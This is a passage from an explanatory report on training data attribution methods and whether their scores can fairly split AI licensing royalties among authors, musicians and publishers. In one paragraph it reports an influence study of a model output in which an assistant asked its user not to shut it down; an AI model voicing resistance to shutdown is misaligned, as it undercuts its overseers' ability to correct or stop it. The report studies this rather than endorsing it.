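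*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated influence in a language model with 52 billion parameters, which still seems to be the largest for which anyone has published such estimates. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the network as independent of the others and splits a layer's curvature into two smaller matrices, one for the signals coming in and one for the gradients coming back. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the full matrix of its curvature, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have a million entries each. EK-FAC then adds one correction per weight to recover some of the lost accuracy.

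This made the Hessian practical to compute with, but the researchers still had to compute a gradient for every training passage they considered. They used each gradient for dozens of outputs and searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed some passages more influential than the ones they found. They also left out some of the network's parameters and looked only at the model's initial training, before the later stages that turn it into a chatbot. They tested how well their estimates answered the question that Bae and colleagues had identified, not how well they predicted the results of retraining.

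Influence was spread over many passages instead of a handful, so the outputs they studied mostly weren't copies of a few sources. In one output, an assistant asked its user not to shut it down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with that output, and two of them were about Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a computer called Hal struggles to part with its crew. Larger models seem to draw on themes as well as wording, which makes their sources much harder to recognise by eye.

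Other methods save money by compressing the gradients. For a billion-parameter model, one gradient takes up about two gigabytes, so storing one for each of a billion documents would take two exabytes. *TRAK* (2023) reduces each gradient to a short list of random combinations of its entries. At 4,000 numbers per document, a billion documents would need about eight terabytes. TRAK then averages its scores over several trained models to reduce noise. But too much compression distorts the results. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's top example matched the correct one in 68% of cases with 1,350 numbers per example and in 26% with 450.

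LoGra, which Sang Choe and colleagues developed for language models, compresses the gradients within each layer without first computing them in full. The compressed gradients can be reused for many outputs.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead computes the influence exactly. It works backwards from the finished model through every training update, adding up how the weight given to each work affected the final output. It doesn't need to assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. The only approximation left is that the output changes in a straight line as a work's weight changes. An exact answer requires fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so MAGIC measures a work's influence on one particular model, not on the average model that the same data could have produced.

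| Method | Main approximation | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang's sampling | Estimates the inverse Hessian from random examples | Up to thousands of steps for each output |
| EK-FAC | Treats layers as independent and simplifies each one | One large calculation, then gradients for the works, shared among outputs |
| TRAK | Compresses gradients at random | Gradients from several models, which it can reuse |
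| LoGra | Compresses gradients layer by layer | Gradients from one model, which it can reuse |
| MAGIC | Assumes only that effects follow a straight line | Three to five times the cost of training for each output |

MAGIC is too expensive for routine use. If a model cost $10 million to train, tracing one answer would cost $30 million to $50 million. MAGIC also works only if a slight change in the data's weights leads to a predictable change in the model. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so a developer may have to adapt the procedure before training begins.

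### Testing predictions against retraining

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score. It has four steps:

1. Remove a random part of the training data, such as 1%, and repeat this to create many different subsets.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and measure its loss on a chosen output.
3. Use the attribution method to predict each of those losses without retraining.
4. Compare the ranking of the predicted losses with the ranking of the real ones. Perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.

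Ilyas and Engstrom ran this test on three models. With 1% of the data removed, the scores were roughly as follows.

| Model | Task | MAGIC | TRAK and EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Classifying small images | 0.96 | About 0.25 |
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | Close to 1 | Below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B, 2 billion parameters | Fine-tuning to follow instructions | 0.97 | No better than guessing |

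Removing as much as 20% of the data made MAGIC less accurate, because its linear approximation fits large changes less well. Its exact estimates are therefore a poor guide to the total value of a large group of works.

Both language-model tests covered only fine-tuning, which uses far less data than the initial training. Nobody seems to have run the test on the full training of a commercial chatbot, because that would mean repeating the training for each of many subsets of the data.

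A good score also doesn't guarantee that the predicted effects are the right size. If the true effects of removing three groups of works are 1, 2 and 3, predictions of 100, 200 and 300 would score a perfect 1. MAGIC's predictions were on the right scale, but TRAK's and EK-FAC's were off by orders of magnitude. A researcher who wants a list of influential works can ignore the scale, but it matters for turning the predictions into payments.

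In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to what a payment scheme would need. They removed one creator's whole catalogue at a time from a music generator's training data and compared the real effects with the estimates. Two methods could rank creators similarly and still give them scores that differed by orders of magnitude. For six of the 22 catalogues, EK-FAC's scores tended to fall as the true contribution rose. D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for this type of generator, had the same problem with three catalogues.

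Results for language models are mixed too. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing or reweighting data. But a benchmark from October 2026 shows that the methods that need less computation may have room to improve.

### Can the methods find a known source?

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attribution methods on a case where the right answer is known. The researchers invented functions that always return the same value, wrote documents describing them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on those documents. The model couldn't have learned the answers anywhere else, so a good attribution method should rank the documents about a function above all others.

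With one document per function, TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per function, it put fewer than 10% of them in its top 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%, and LoGra's stayed below 35% throughout. These drops are worrying because real training data is full of different documents that state the same fact. When the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the questions, TRAK found almost nothing.

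Part of the problem is that the usual formula gives little weight to words the model has learned well. The gradient for each word includes the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to that word. Suppose a biography says that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. If the trained model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 99% at that point, the factor cuts the word's gradient to a hundredth, while a surprising but irrelevant word elsewhere in the biography keeps most of its weight. Standard methods also average over the whole document, which dilutes the effect of the few words that contain the fact.

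Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. Across six methods, this raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. They then tested the changes on an existing set of real facts by removing the documents each method ranked highest, retraining the model, and measuring how far its accuracy on those facts fell. The first change alone increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. This is probably the best evidence in 2026 that methods practical to run can get better, but it comes from short factual answers, and a novel's influence on a model's style may not come from just a few words.

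*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, November 2026) examined what the top-ranked passages contain. The researchers trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch, one on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences most relevant to a set of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then picked the 261 facts that only the first model had learned and used K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, to find the ten most influential sentences for each fact.

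Only 19% of those sentences named both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. Another 66% named just one. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

The fragments scored highly partly because an adjustment gives more weight to a single name in a very short sentence, which looks like a flaw in the measurement. But the scores may also reflect real influence. Wikipedia has far more sentences that mention Paris alone than sentences that mention it with France, and all of them may make the model more likely to answer "Paris". So the sentence that states the fact isn't necessarily the most influential. If payments were based on these scores, a reporter who established where somebody was born could earn less than a website that printed the town's name at the top of every article.

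The models in this test were very small by current standards. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Their own results were better for some rules of grammar. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential examples used the same construction.

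### Influence and resemblance

Several tools that take less computation than influence functions search for training data that resembles an output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its open models, finds passages of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Similarity search converts each text, picture or song into a list of numbers and finds the closest lists, so it can find a paraphrase or a similar-sounding melody.

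None of these tools measures whether the training data caused the output. A model's answer might contain a sentence that appears in a blog post and on 500 other sites, and the model would have written the same sentence without the blog. Two novelists with similar styles could get nearly the same similarity score, even if the model had learned from only one of them.

Influence can also come from data that doesn't look similar. In one of Koh and Liang's experiments, a photograph of a dog was among the training images that most helped a network recognise a fish. In another, with a much simpler model that distinguished 1s from 7s, some images of a 7 made it less likely to recognise another 7. A similarity search would have counted those images as helpful.

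Still, BM25 beat most of the influence methods on Yu and colleagues' invented facts, because each function had a unique name that appeared in both the question and the right documents. In Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests, all of BM25's top ten results for sentences with words such as "himself" used the right construction. But it did worse than the best influence method on facts, because it couldn't distinguish a sentence about Paris and France from any other sentence about France.

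For memorised text, matching is usually a better tool than influence functions. The Munich court that ruled on song lyrics needed to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced them, and anyone can check that by comparing two texts. A songwriter can understand a match and dispute it, which is much harder with an influence score. When a model's output isn't copied, its resemblance to a work is weak evidence that it came from that work. A scheme that paid creators for resemblance would therefore need a different justification from one that paid them for contribution.

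### What an auditor would need

A chatbot's public website isn't enough to calculate influence, because computing gradients requires the model's parameters. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, describe what an independent auditor would receive in an idealised scheme: authentic copies of the training data, the exact model that produced the output, and the output itself. (They also show that a developer can shift TRAK and LoGra scores even under those conditions.)

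Auditors need access to the real training data because the formula gives a score to any text, even one the model never saw. The score for an unseen book estimates what adding that book would do, but it looks like any other score. Auditors therefore need a reliable record of which works the developer used and how often each one appeared.

The more accurate methods need more information about how the model was trained. MAGIC requires the training software, the order of the data and either checkpoints (copies of the model saved throughout training) or enough information to recreate them. A developer that didn't keep these can't supply them later. An auditor would also need the data from later stages of training, which Grosse and colleagues' study left out.

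Several free software libraries can do attribution on large language models, including *dattri-LLM* (2026) and Bergson, which Sindlinger and colleagues used. Computing is more expensive, since even a compressed method has to process every work at least once. Most creators couldn't afford the computing or the experts, so a collecting society or a regulator would have to do the audit for them.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. A developer could do this to deny that a book influenced a model, or a publisher to claim that it did. Requiring both sides to agree on a method before anyone sees the results would prevent this, but it wouldn't make the method accurate.

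Commercial developers rarely give outsiders access to their training data, and the parameters of the most advanced models are usually secret too. Outsiders could audit Comma, the model trained on openly licensed text, because its developers published both the model and the data. But the people who wrote that text had already allowed others to use it for free.

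## Can attribution scores divide the money fairly?

Attribution scores can so far divide the money fairly only in limited cases. When an AI search engine writes an answer from five articles, a developer can measure what each article added and split a payment accordingly. When a model has been trained on millions of works, the scores are too inaccurate to set individual payments, and both developers and creators can manipulate the scores in their own favour. Even with perfect scores, people would still disagree about whether payment should be based on a work's influence on a model.

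### The Shapley value

Suppose a developer trains a model on three works, A, B and C. A and B are nearly identical, so the model gains €6 of value from either one or from both together. C covers a different subject and adds €4, so the three works add €10 in total.

If each work earned its leave-one-out value, C would get €4 and A and B would get nothing, because the model loses no value when either one is removed as long as it has the other. That would leave €6 unassigned. If each work instead earned what it would be worth alone, the payments would total €16, which is more than the €10 the model gained from all three.

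The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, avoids both problems. Imagine the works joining the training data one at a time, in every possible order. A work's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it arrives:

φ(*i*) = (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* + *i*) − *v*(*P*)]

Here *n* is the number of works, *P* is the group of works that arrived before work *i*, and *v* is the value of a model trained on a given group. The sum covers all *n*! orders. A adds €6 in the half of them where it arrives before B and nothing in the other half, so its value is €3. B's value is also €3, and C's is €4.

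Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to the total value.
- Symmetry: two works that would add the same amount to any group get the same payment.
- Dummy: a work that adds the same fixed amount to every group gets exactly that amount, so a work that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a developer earns money from two products, a work's payment for both together is the sum of its payments for each.

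This is a strong argument for the rule if payment should follow contribution. None of the conditions concerns effort or lost income.

The calculation requires the value of a separate model trained on each possible group of works. Five works form 32 groups, 20 form about a million, and 30 form about a billion.

The rule is also easy to cheat. If A's owner registers a duplicate under another name, three nearly identical works split the €6 and each earns €2. A's owner now collects €4 and B's owner falls from €3 to €2, although the duplicate doesn't improve the model.

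### From Shapley values to royalties

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the idea to training data in 2019 and called it Data Shapley. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains, their software picks random orders instead of trying them all, adds the examples one at a time, and records how much each one improves the model. Once new examples make almost no difference, it stops and counts the rest as zero. This is practical for small models but not for a chatbot, because the model must be trained again after each addition. A single random order of 1,000 catalogues could take 1,000 training runs.

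The method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by calculating each example's Shapley value within every small update to the model, then adding up the results. The values of all the examples sum to the total improvement in the model's loss. But the developer must have the test data ready before training begins, according to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024). That is a serious limitation for royalties, because nobody knows in advance what users will ask for.

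*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes valuing a group of works by how likely a model trained on them would be to produce the output a user bought. Suppose that adding Monet's paintings to a collection of free pictures makes a model 1,000 times more likely to generate a particular image. Adding Van Gogh's makes it 10 times more likely, and adding both makes it 10,000 times more likely. The method uses logarithms, so these gains count as 3, 1 and 4. The owner of Monet's paintings would get three quarters of the royalty, and the owner of Van Gogh's would get a quarter.

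They tested this on four painters, the logos of four brands and five collections of text. With so few owners, they could fine-tune a model on different combinations of the owners' works. The results were mostly sensible. A picture in a painter's style earned that painter the largest share, and a medical abstract earned the largest share for the collection of medical abstracts.

The researchers also asked for logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which weren't among the four brands. Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google received nearly equal shares, which the researchers consider correct. But the shares always add up to 100%, so the four brands would split a full royalty for a logo their work hardly influenced. It would make more sense to reduce the royalty when the works eligible for payment had little effect on the output.

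The same rule can set the developer's share if the developer counts as a contributor without whom the works produce nothing. In the example with A, B and C, the developer would get €6, C €2, and A and B €1 each. With 99 copies of A in place of A and B, the developer would take 99% of the €6 that the copies are jointly worth. Four reasonable-sounding conditions can therefore leave creators with very little if their works resemble many others.

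Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a few owners. They warn that very small owners would receive tiny royalties, determined mostly by noise.

### Royalties for generated songs

YouTube's Content ID software recognises songs in people's videos and can direct a video's revenue to the song's owner. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an equivalent for AI music. The system would estimate how much each training song influenced a generated one, then multiply that estimate by how often people played the generated song.

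The attribution estimates were checked against retraining, as in the linear datamodeling score. On two music datasets, the rank correlation was 0.30 and 0.37 for TRAK, and 0.35 and 0.41 for LoGra. The estimates are much better than guessing, but they would still put many songs in the wrong order.

Resemblance predicted the real effects far less well. Three software measures of how alike two pieces sound had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with them, and human listeners' ratings followed a similar pattern. Resemblance did identify the few most influential songs. But when Deng and colleagues removed training pieces that had high influence scores and didn't sound like the output, the model became less likely to produce that output, so a scheme that pays for resemblance would pay nothing to the owners of some pieces that influenced it.

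Even with attribution scores, someone has to decide how many songs earn a royalty from each output and how to split it among them. Deng and colleagues simulated this with 500 generated pieces and 28,000 training pieces. The table gives the share of all royalties that went to the best-paid 1%.

| Training pieces paid per output | Equal split | Split by score | Split by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
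| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

If only the top piece earns money, at most 500 of the 28,000 pieces can earn anything. Paying 500 pieces equally spreads the money widely, but it pays the most influential piece no more than the 500th. Deng and colleagues describe this choice as a setting the platform can adjust. It would be strange to leave it to the platform alone, since record labels and obscure songwriters would want opposite settings.

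### When is a fixed fee better?

Zhang and colleagues take the inaccuracy of the scores as given and ask what contract a creator should have. In their framework, an AI music platform pays each creator

*f* + *ρ* × *s* × *R*

where *f* is a fixed fee, *ρ* is a royalty rate, *s* is the measured contribution of the creator's catalogue, and *R* is the platform's revenue. The royalty ties pay to contribution, but a noisy score makes it partly a gamble. The rate that balances the two is

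*ρ* = *I* / *α*

capped at 100%. Here *I* is how well the score tracks the true contribution, normally between 0 and 1, and *α* is how strongly the creator dislikes unpredictable income. With an *α* of 2, a perfect score would justify a royalty rate of 50%. If *I* is 0.05, roughly the middle of the range for the catalogues they measured, the rate falls to 2.5% and nearly all the money should come as a fixed fee.

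At most one of the 22 catalogues in the audio test had scores accurate enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. In a second test, on written melodies and harmonies by 100 artists, none did. To close half the gap between today's scores and perfect ones, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to improve 25- to 40-fold.

In this framework, a platform that cares only about profit would never offer a royalty, however good the scores, because it would have to raise the fixed fee to compensate creators for the risk. Royalties therefore need another justification, such as a belief that pay should follow contribution.

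Creators can still share in AI companies' growth. A collecting society can charge the companies a percentage of revenue and divide the money by a simple rule, such as equal shares, so that nobody's income depends on a noisy score.

### What are companies selling?

Attribution is already a commercial product in music. The licence from STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, requires developers to use attribution technology, and STIM's preferred supplier is a start-up called Sureel. CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes the technology as neutral and says "each AI output can be traced back" to the works that influenced it.

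STIM is more careful. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and uses it only to divide the money from generated music, while sharing the money for training equally among all the works in the licence. Initially, it will collect monthly analyses from developers to evaluate attribution. If the scores prove unreliable, it will divide the money from generated music according to how the service used the works in training. This seems a sensible way to introduce attribution, because songwriters still get paid if the technology fails.

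Sureel's method is proprietary. According to *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*, a patent describes sets of numbers that the software learns while the model trains and later uses to calculate each work's percentage influence. Developers have to build the method in from the start, so it can't divide money for models that already exist.

Sureel's neutrality is also in doubt. Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI* reports that Warner, one of the three big record companies, has bought Sureel. Warner would earn more if Sureel's software gave Warner's songs higher scores. There is no sign that Warner has interfered, but songwriters signed to its competitors have good reason to want an outside audit.

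Musical AI, a Canadian company, makes similar claims. Interspace Music's *SOCAN and Musical AI Partner on AI Music Attribution and Compensation* says the company's software identifies the recordings that influenced an output and expresses their contributions as percentages. In July 2026, the Canadian songwriters' society SOCAN (2026) announced a collaboration with Musical AI to explore consent, attribution and reporting. SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* calls the relationship "exploratory".

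Neither Sureel nor Musical AI seems to have published a comparison of its percentages with the results of retraining. Any method can produce percentages that look precise and add up to 100%, even if they are wrong. For example, if the real contributions of three songs are 50%, 30% and 20%, software could still produce 20%, 30% and 50%.

ProRata, a California company, does attribution for AI search. Its search engine, Gist, generates answers from articles that publishers have licensed and estimates how much each article contributed. ProRata promises publishers half the revenue. It doesn't seem to have published a test against leave-one-out results either, but its problem is much easier because the articles given to the model are known. If there were five, ProRata could generate or score the answer with all 32 combinations and calculate exact Shapley values without training any models. Those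 values would cover only the articles given to the model, not the works it was trained on.

People in the music business disagree about whether attribution is good enough to use. Jaybird's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* quotes Drew Silverstein, president of the music company SourceAudio, who calls attribution "flawed in AI" and prefers a negotiated price for training. The law firm Venable (2026) argues, in effect, that attribution need only be "fit-for-purpose", since music royalties already depend on samples, proxies and negotiated rules.

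Venable is right that creators accept rough measurements, as they already do with photocopying surveys. The errors in those surveys are partly random, so they tend to cancel out over the years, and neither the people who pay nor the people who earn have much control over them. Attribution errors, however, can push the same creator's score in the same direction every month, and they come from a model trained by the company that owes the money.

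### Can a developer lower its own bill?

Keating and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested this directly. They trained a small language model, with about 11 million parameters, on 20 popular out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They treated five of the books as free for the developer to use and the other 15 as the property of authors the developer had to pay. They repeated the test with five different choices of free books.

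The model wrote continuations of 200 extracts, ten from each book. At five points in each continuation, an imaginary auditor found the 1,000 most influential training examples and split the payment equally among them. The developer paid nothing for shares that went to the free books. At first, the 15 authors received 72 cents of each dollar, close to the 75 cents they would get if every book earned the same.

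The developer then trained the model further on the authors' books. In the stronger versions, the developer also made the model unlearn the free books by adjusting its parameters so that it predicted them less well. The developer didn't know which attribution method the auditor would use and never saw any scores.

| Version of the model | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra | Correct predictions on the authors' books | Continuations matched to the right book |
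|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72 cents | 72 cents | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Further training only | 65 cents | 67 cents | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| With mild unlearning | 47 cents | 61 cents | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| With stronger unlearning | 26 cents | 60 cents | 48.4% | 82.1% |

The model predicted the next character in passages it hadn't trained on. For the last column, another AI model read each continuation and chose which of the 20 books it sounded most like. So the developer's model imitated the authors more recognisably while they received less money. Under TRAK, the payment to the author who lost the largest percentage fell from 13 cents to about one cent.

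This probably happens because attribution methods tend to give low scores to text that a model has learned well, which is also why they undervalued "Warsaw" in Marie Curie's biography. Further training on the authors' books therefore lowers those books' scores, while unlearning the free books raises theirs.

This is good evidence that the payment rule has a flaw, but weak evidence that a large AI company would exploit it. A commercial model can be thousands of times bigger, and it learns from far more than 20 books. When the payment dropped to 26 cents, prediction accuracy also fell from 68% to 48%, which would ruin a product. Developers also don't normally make a model unlearn public-domain text. Further training alone is much more common, and it cost the authors only 7 cents under TRAK and 5 under LoGra. Even that reduced accuracy, probably because the model had started to memorise the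 books.

Still, a few cents matter when a company owes hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer could say it only wanted a better model. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) found that developers could also alter the influence scores of much simpler models, but it left large models to future research.

Part of the solution is to set the total payment independently of the scores. If a developer owes creators 5% of its revenue whatever the scores are, it gains nothing by shifting influence to free books. It could still favour some creators over others, and might have a reason to if it were part-owned by a record label. In a separate demonstration, Keating and colleagues trained a model on two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, and cut George Lucas's share from 45 cents to 10 while the model continued to write about Luke and the Death Star.

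### Can creators raise their own pay?

Creators can also cheat, most simply by submitting duplicates. In an experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), two parties supplied images of handwritten digits. As one party submitted more copies of the same images, its total Shapley value rose and the honest party's fell.

A creator can also gain by splitting her work across several names. Suppose two owners hold works that are worth €12 together and nothing apart, so each gets €6. One owner then registers her work as two halves under different names, and the model needs both. There are now three equally necessary contributors who get €4 each, so she collects €8. Burnat and Davidson (2026) use a similar example in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* to prove that no rule can pay every registered name its exact Shapley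 value and also stop people from profiting by adding names.

Creators can also raise their scores with changes too small to notice. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), a different Wang and Deng from the ones who proposed royalty shares, tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*. They assumed that creators submit new works regularly and that the most influential examples earn a fixed amount. Their simplest attack alters a work slightly so that the developer's current model predicts it poorly, because attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores. It raised the cheat's share of the money to between 185% and 643% of the honest level, so a photographer who should have earned €100 could have earned between €185 and €643. A more elaborate attack, which trains imitation models to predict the scores, raised the share to between 200% and 456%.

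Burnat and Davidson defend against this by grouping near-copies and treating each group as a single contributor. On small simulated tasks, this cut the earnings of someone who submitted copies from 1.74 times the honest level to 0.96 times, so submitting copies was no longer profitable.

But grouping alone isn't enough. In the example with A and B, the software would put A, its duplicate and B into one group worth €6. If every registered name in the group gets an equal share, A's owner still collects €4. The scheme also has to identify which names belong to the same person. It needs the same information to catch someone who splits a collection into dissimilar parts, because comparing the works wouldn't reveal the split. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related trick, in which a company spreads its data among shell companies, and offers a formula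 that removes the gain.

Some defences hurt honest creators. One reduces the pay of works that resemble others, and *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) shows that it also penalises works that are similar by coincidence. Two photographers who take nearly the same picture of the Eiffel Tower would both lose money.

Identity checks seem more promising than more sophisticated formulas. Collecting societies already ask members for their legal names and bank details, and a small fee for each registration would make it unprofitable to split a work into hundreds of parts. Neither measure would catch invisible specks, though. Creators also shouldn't report their own scores, because Zhang and colleagues prove that under a contract like theirs, a risk-averse creator gains by making the reported scores look steadier than they are, even if the average stays the same.

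### Which division is fair?

Suppose nobody cheats and the scores are perfect. A society has €12,000 to divide among a thriller writer, a historian who spent six years in archives, and a blogger who writes short programming tips. All the figures are invented.

| Standard | Thriller writer | Historian | Blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the model's outputs | €2,400 | €1,200 | €8,400 |
| Use of the works in AI search | €1,200 | €4,800 | €6,000 |
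| Hours of work | €1,500 | €10,000 | €500 |
| Income lost to AI | €9,000 | €1,500 | €1,500 |
| Equal shares | €4,000 | €4,000 | €4,000 |

The blogger does best if the money is divided by influence, because many people ask chatbots for help with code. The historian does best if it is divided by hours of work, and the thriller writer does best if it is divided by lost income, because she has lost readers to AI-generated thrillers. Each can make a reasonable case, and better measurement wouldn't settle which division is fair.

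Influence conflicts with effort most sharply when works overlap. Say A is a newspaper investigation that cost €50,000, and B is another website's summary of it that took an hour to write. If the model could learn the same facts from either, the symmetry condition requires equal payments of €3. That result is perverse because the summary wouldn't exist without the investigation. Burnat and Davidson mention a variant of the Shapley value that can give originals priority, but it needs a reliable record of who copied whom.

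Paying for effort would fix this, but it would also reward slow writers over fast ones, and a collecting society can't check how many hours a poet spent on a poem. Research costs may be easier to document, at least for news organisations.

It is also unclear who should count as a contributor. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses the Shapley value to divide credit for AI pictures among the training images, the underlying model, the fine-tuning and the user's prompt. This is consistent, since a picture needs all of them. But each added type of contributor can reduce the share left for the people whose pictures trained the model, and most of the other contributors already benefit in some other way.

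Dividing money by how much each work is used suits retrieval, and the Internet Licensing Collective does this. It doesn't suit training, where the closest equivalent is dividing by how much work each creator contributed. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) describes the Shutterstock Contributor Fund, through which the stock-photo company shares its data-licensing revenue with photographers in this way. Under this rule, a photographer who contributed 10,000 hasty snapshots earns 100 times as much as one who contributed 100 careful portraits.

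Equal shares have a similar problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as one share. If every work earns the same, a novelist could earn more by publishing each chapter as a separate book. If every person earns the same, someone who wrote one song gets as much as someone who wrote 300. These rules are easy to understand, though, and a creator who thinks her payment is wrong can count her own works, whereas she can't recalculate an influence score.

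Payment for lost income comes closest to the ordinary meaning of compensation. But it would give a strong claim to an illustrator who loses her business to a model trained entirely on other people's pictures, though she would have no claim if payment depended on her work's influence. Lost income is also hard to prove, since a novelist's sales may fall because of AI, a bad book or a recession.

Paying for influence can increase the harm. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells pictures by two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI pictures from a model trained on both creators' work. Without payment for training, the weaker creator stays only if her pictures sell. The platform wants to keep her pictures in its training data, so it prices creators' work low enough that she still has customers.

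If the platform has to share its AI revenue with a creator, that income is enough to keep her on the platform. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work, and all her customers switch to AI pictures, even though these are no better or cheaper than before. She ends up with no sales but more money, and buyers are worse off.

This theoretical result depends on creators being able to withdraw their work from training. That may be possible on a stock-photo platform, but not for a writer whose work a developer has already scraped. Still, the result shows why payment and protection from competition are different goals. Someone who mainly wants an income might welcome the arrangement, while a photographer who wants people to buy her pictures would hate it.

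The payment rule also affects who stays. Under equal shares, the weaker creator stays even if her pictures contribute little to the model. If payments follow each creator's contribution, hers may be too small to cover her costs, in which case she leaves.

A society can use more than one standard. STIM already uses equal shares for training and attribution for outputs. If the society with €12,000 divided half of it equally and half by use, the thriller writer would get €2,600, the historian €4,400 and the blogger €5,000. Each could check the calculation, though none would get the result they wanted most.

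## How much of the money reaches authors and artists?

When the percentage is public, creators usually get half of the money or less. Many creators get nothing. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) points out that a company that has acquired the rights to a work may not owe the author anything extra when it licenses those rights.

### Did old contracts cover AI?

Most novels and general non-fiction appear under a trade publishing contract, in which the author keeps the copyright and gives the publisher a licence to publish. The contract usually also grants "subsidiary rights", which let the publisher sell translations, magazine extracts or abridgements and share the income with the author. The Authors Guild argues in *AI Licensing for Authors* that these rights cover formats people can read, not model training. Trade contracts also typically leave the author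 with any right they don't expressly grant.

Some publishers have relied on clauses about "other electronic" rights instead. For most trade books, those clauses seem unlikely to cover AI training, because a model trained on a novel isn't an electronic edition of it. The five biggest trade publishers have so far acted as if they need the author's permission, according to the publishing commentator Jane Friedman.

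Publishers have a better claim over retrieval than over training. A chatbot that summarises a book for its users produces something close to an abridgement, which many contracts already let the publisher license. The Authors Guild's *AI Licensing* accepts this. So an author may control the right to train on her book while her publisher controls, or shares, the right to use it to answer questions.

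Academic and textbook publishers often take the whole copyright, so they can usually license a book without asking its author. The Guild calls that unethical but concedes that it is legal. Cambridge University Press nevertheless asked its authors to opt in, while Johns Hopkins University Press told its authors in 2025 that it would license their books unless they opted out. Johns Hopkins said they could expect less than $100 per title.

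The Authors Guild wants authors to decide title by title, since someone might license an old gardening guide but not a memoir. HarperCollins asked authors to opt in this way for the selected non-fiction titles it offered to Microsoft. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, told Publishers Weekly (2024) that asking them effectively acknowledged that the right was theirs. However, authors who don't reply to an opt-in request miss out on the payment.

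### The author's share and the advance

HarperCollins split the $5,000 it received per title equally with the author. The Authors Guild considers 75% to 85% a fair share for most authors, and its model contract clauses suggest 80% to 90% for training and 50% for retrieval. The Guild reasons that a publisher selling training rights acts much like an agent, and agents commonly take 15%, but that a publisher deserves more if it also prepares the files.

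An author's percentage of AI income can matter less than her advance, the sum a publisher pays her before publication and then recovers from her royalties. Unless the contract says otherwise, the publisher normally recovers the advance from her share of AI income too. Suppose an author received a $20,000 advance and her book has earned back $12,000 of it, leaving $8,000. If an AI company then pays $5,000 for the book, she receives none of it, because her share, whatever the percentage, is less than the $8,000 still to be recovered.

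| Terms | Credited to the author | Cash she receives now | Advance still to earn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, set against the advance | $2,500 | $0 | $5,500 |
| 85%, set against the advance | $4,250 | $0 | $3,750 |
| 50%, paid directly | $2,500 | $2,500 | $8,000 |
| 85%, paid directly | $4,250 | $4,250 | $8,000 |

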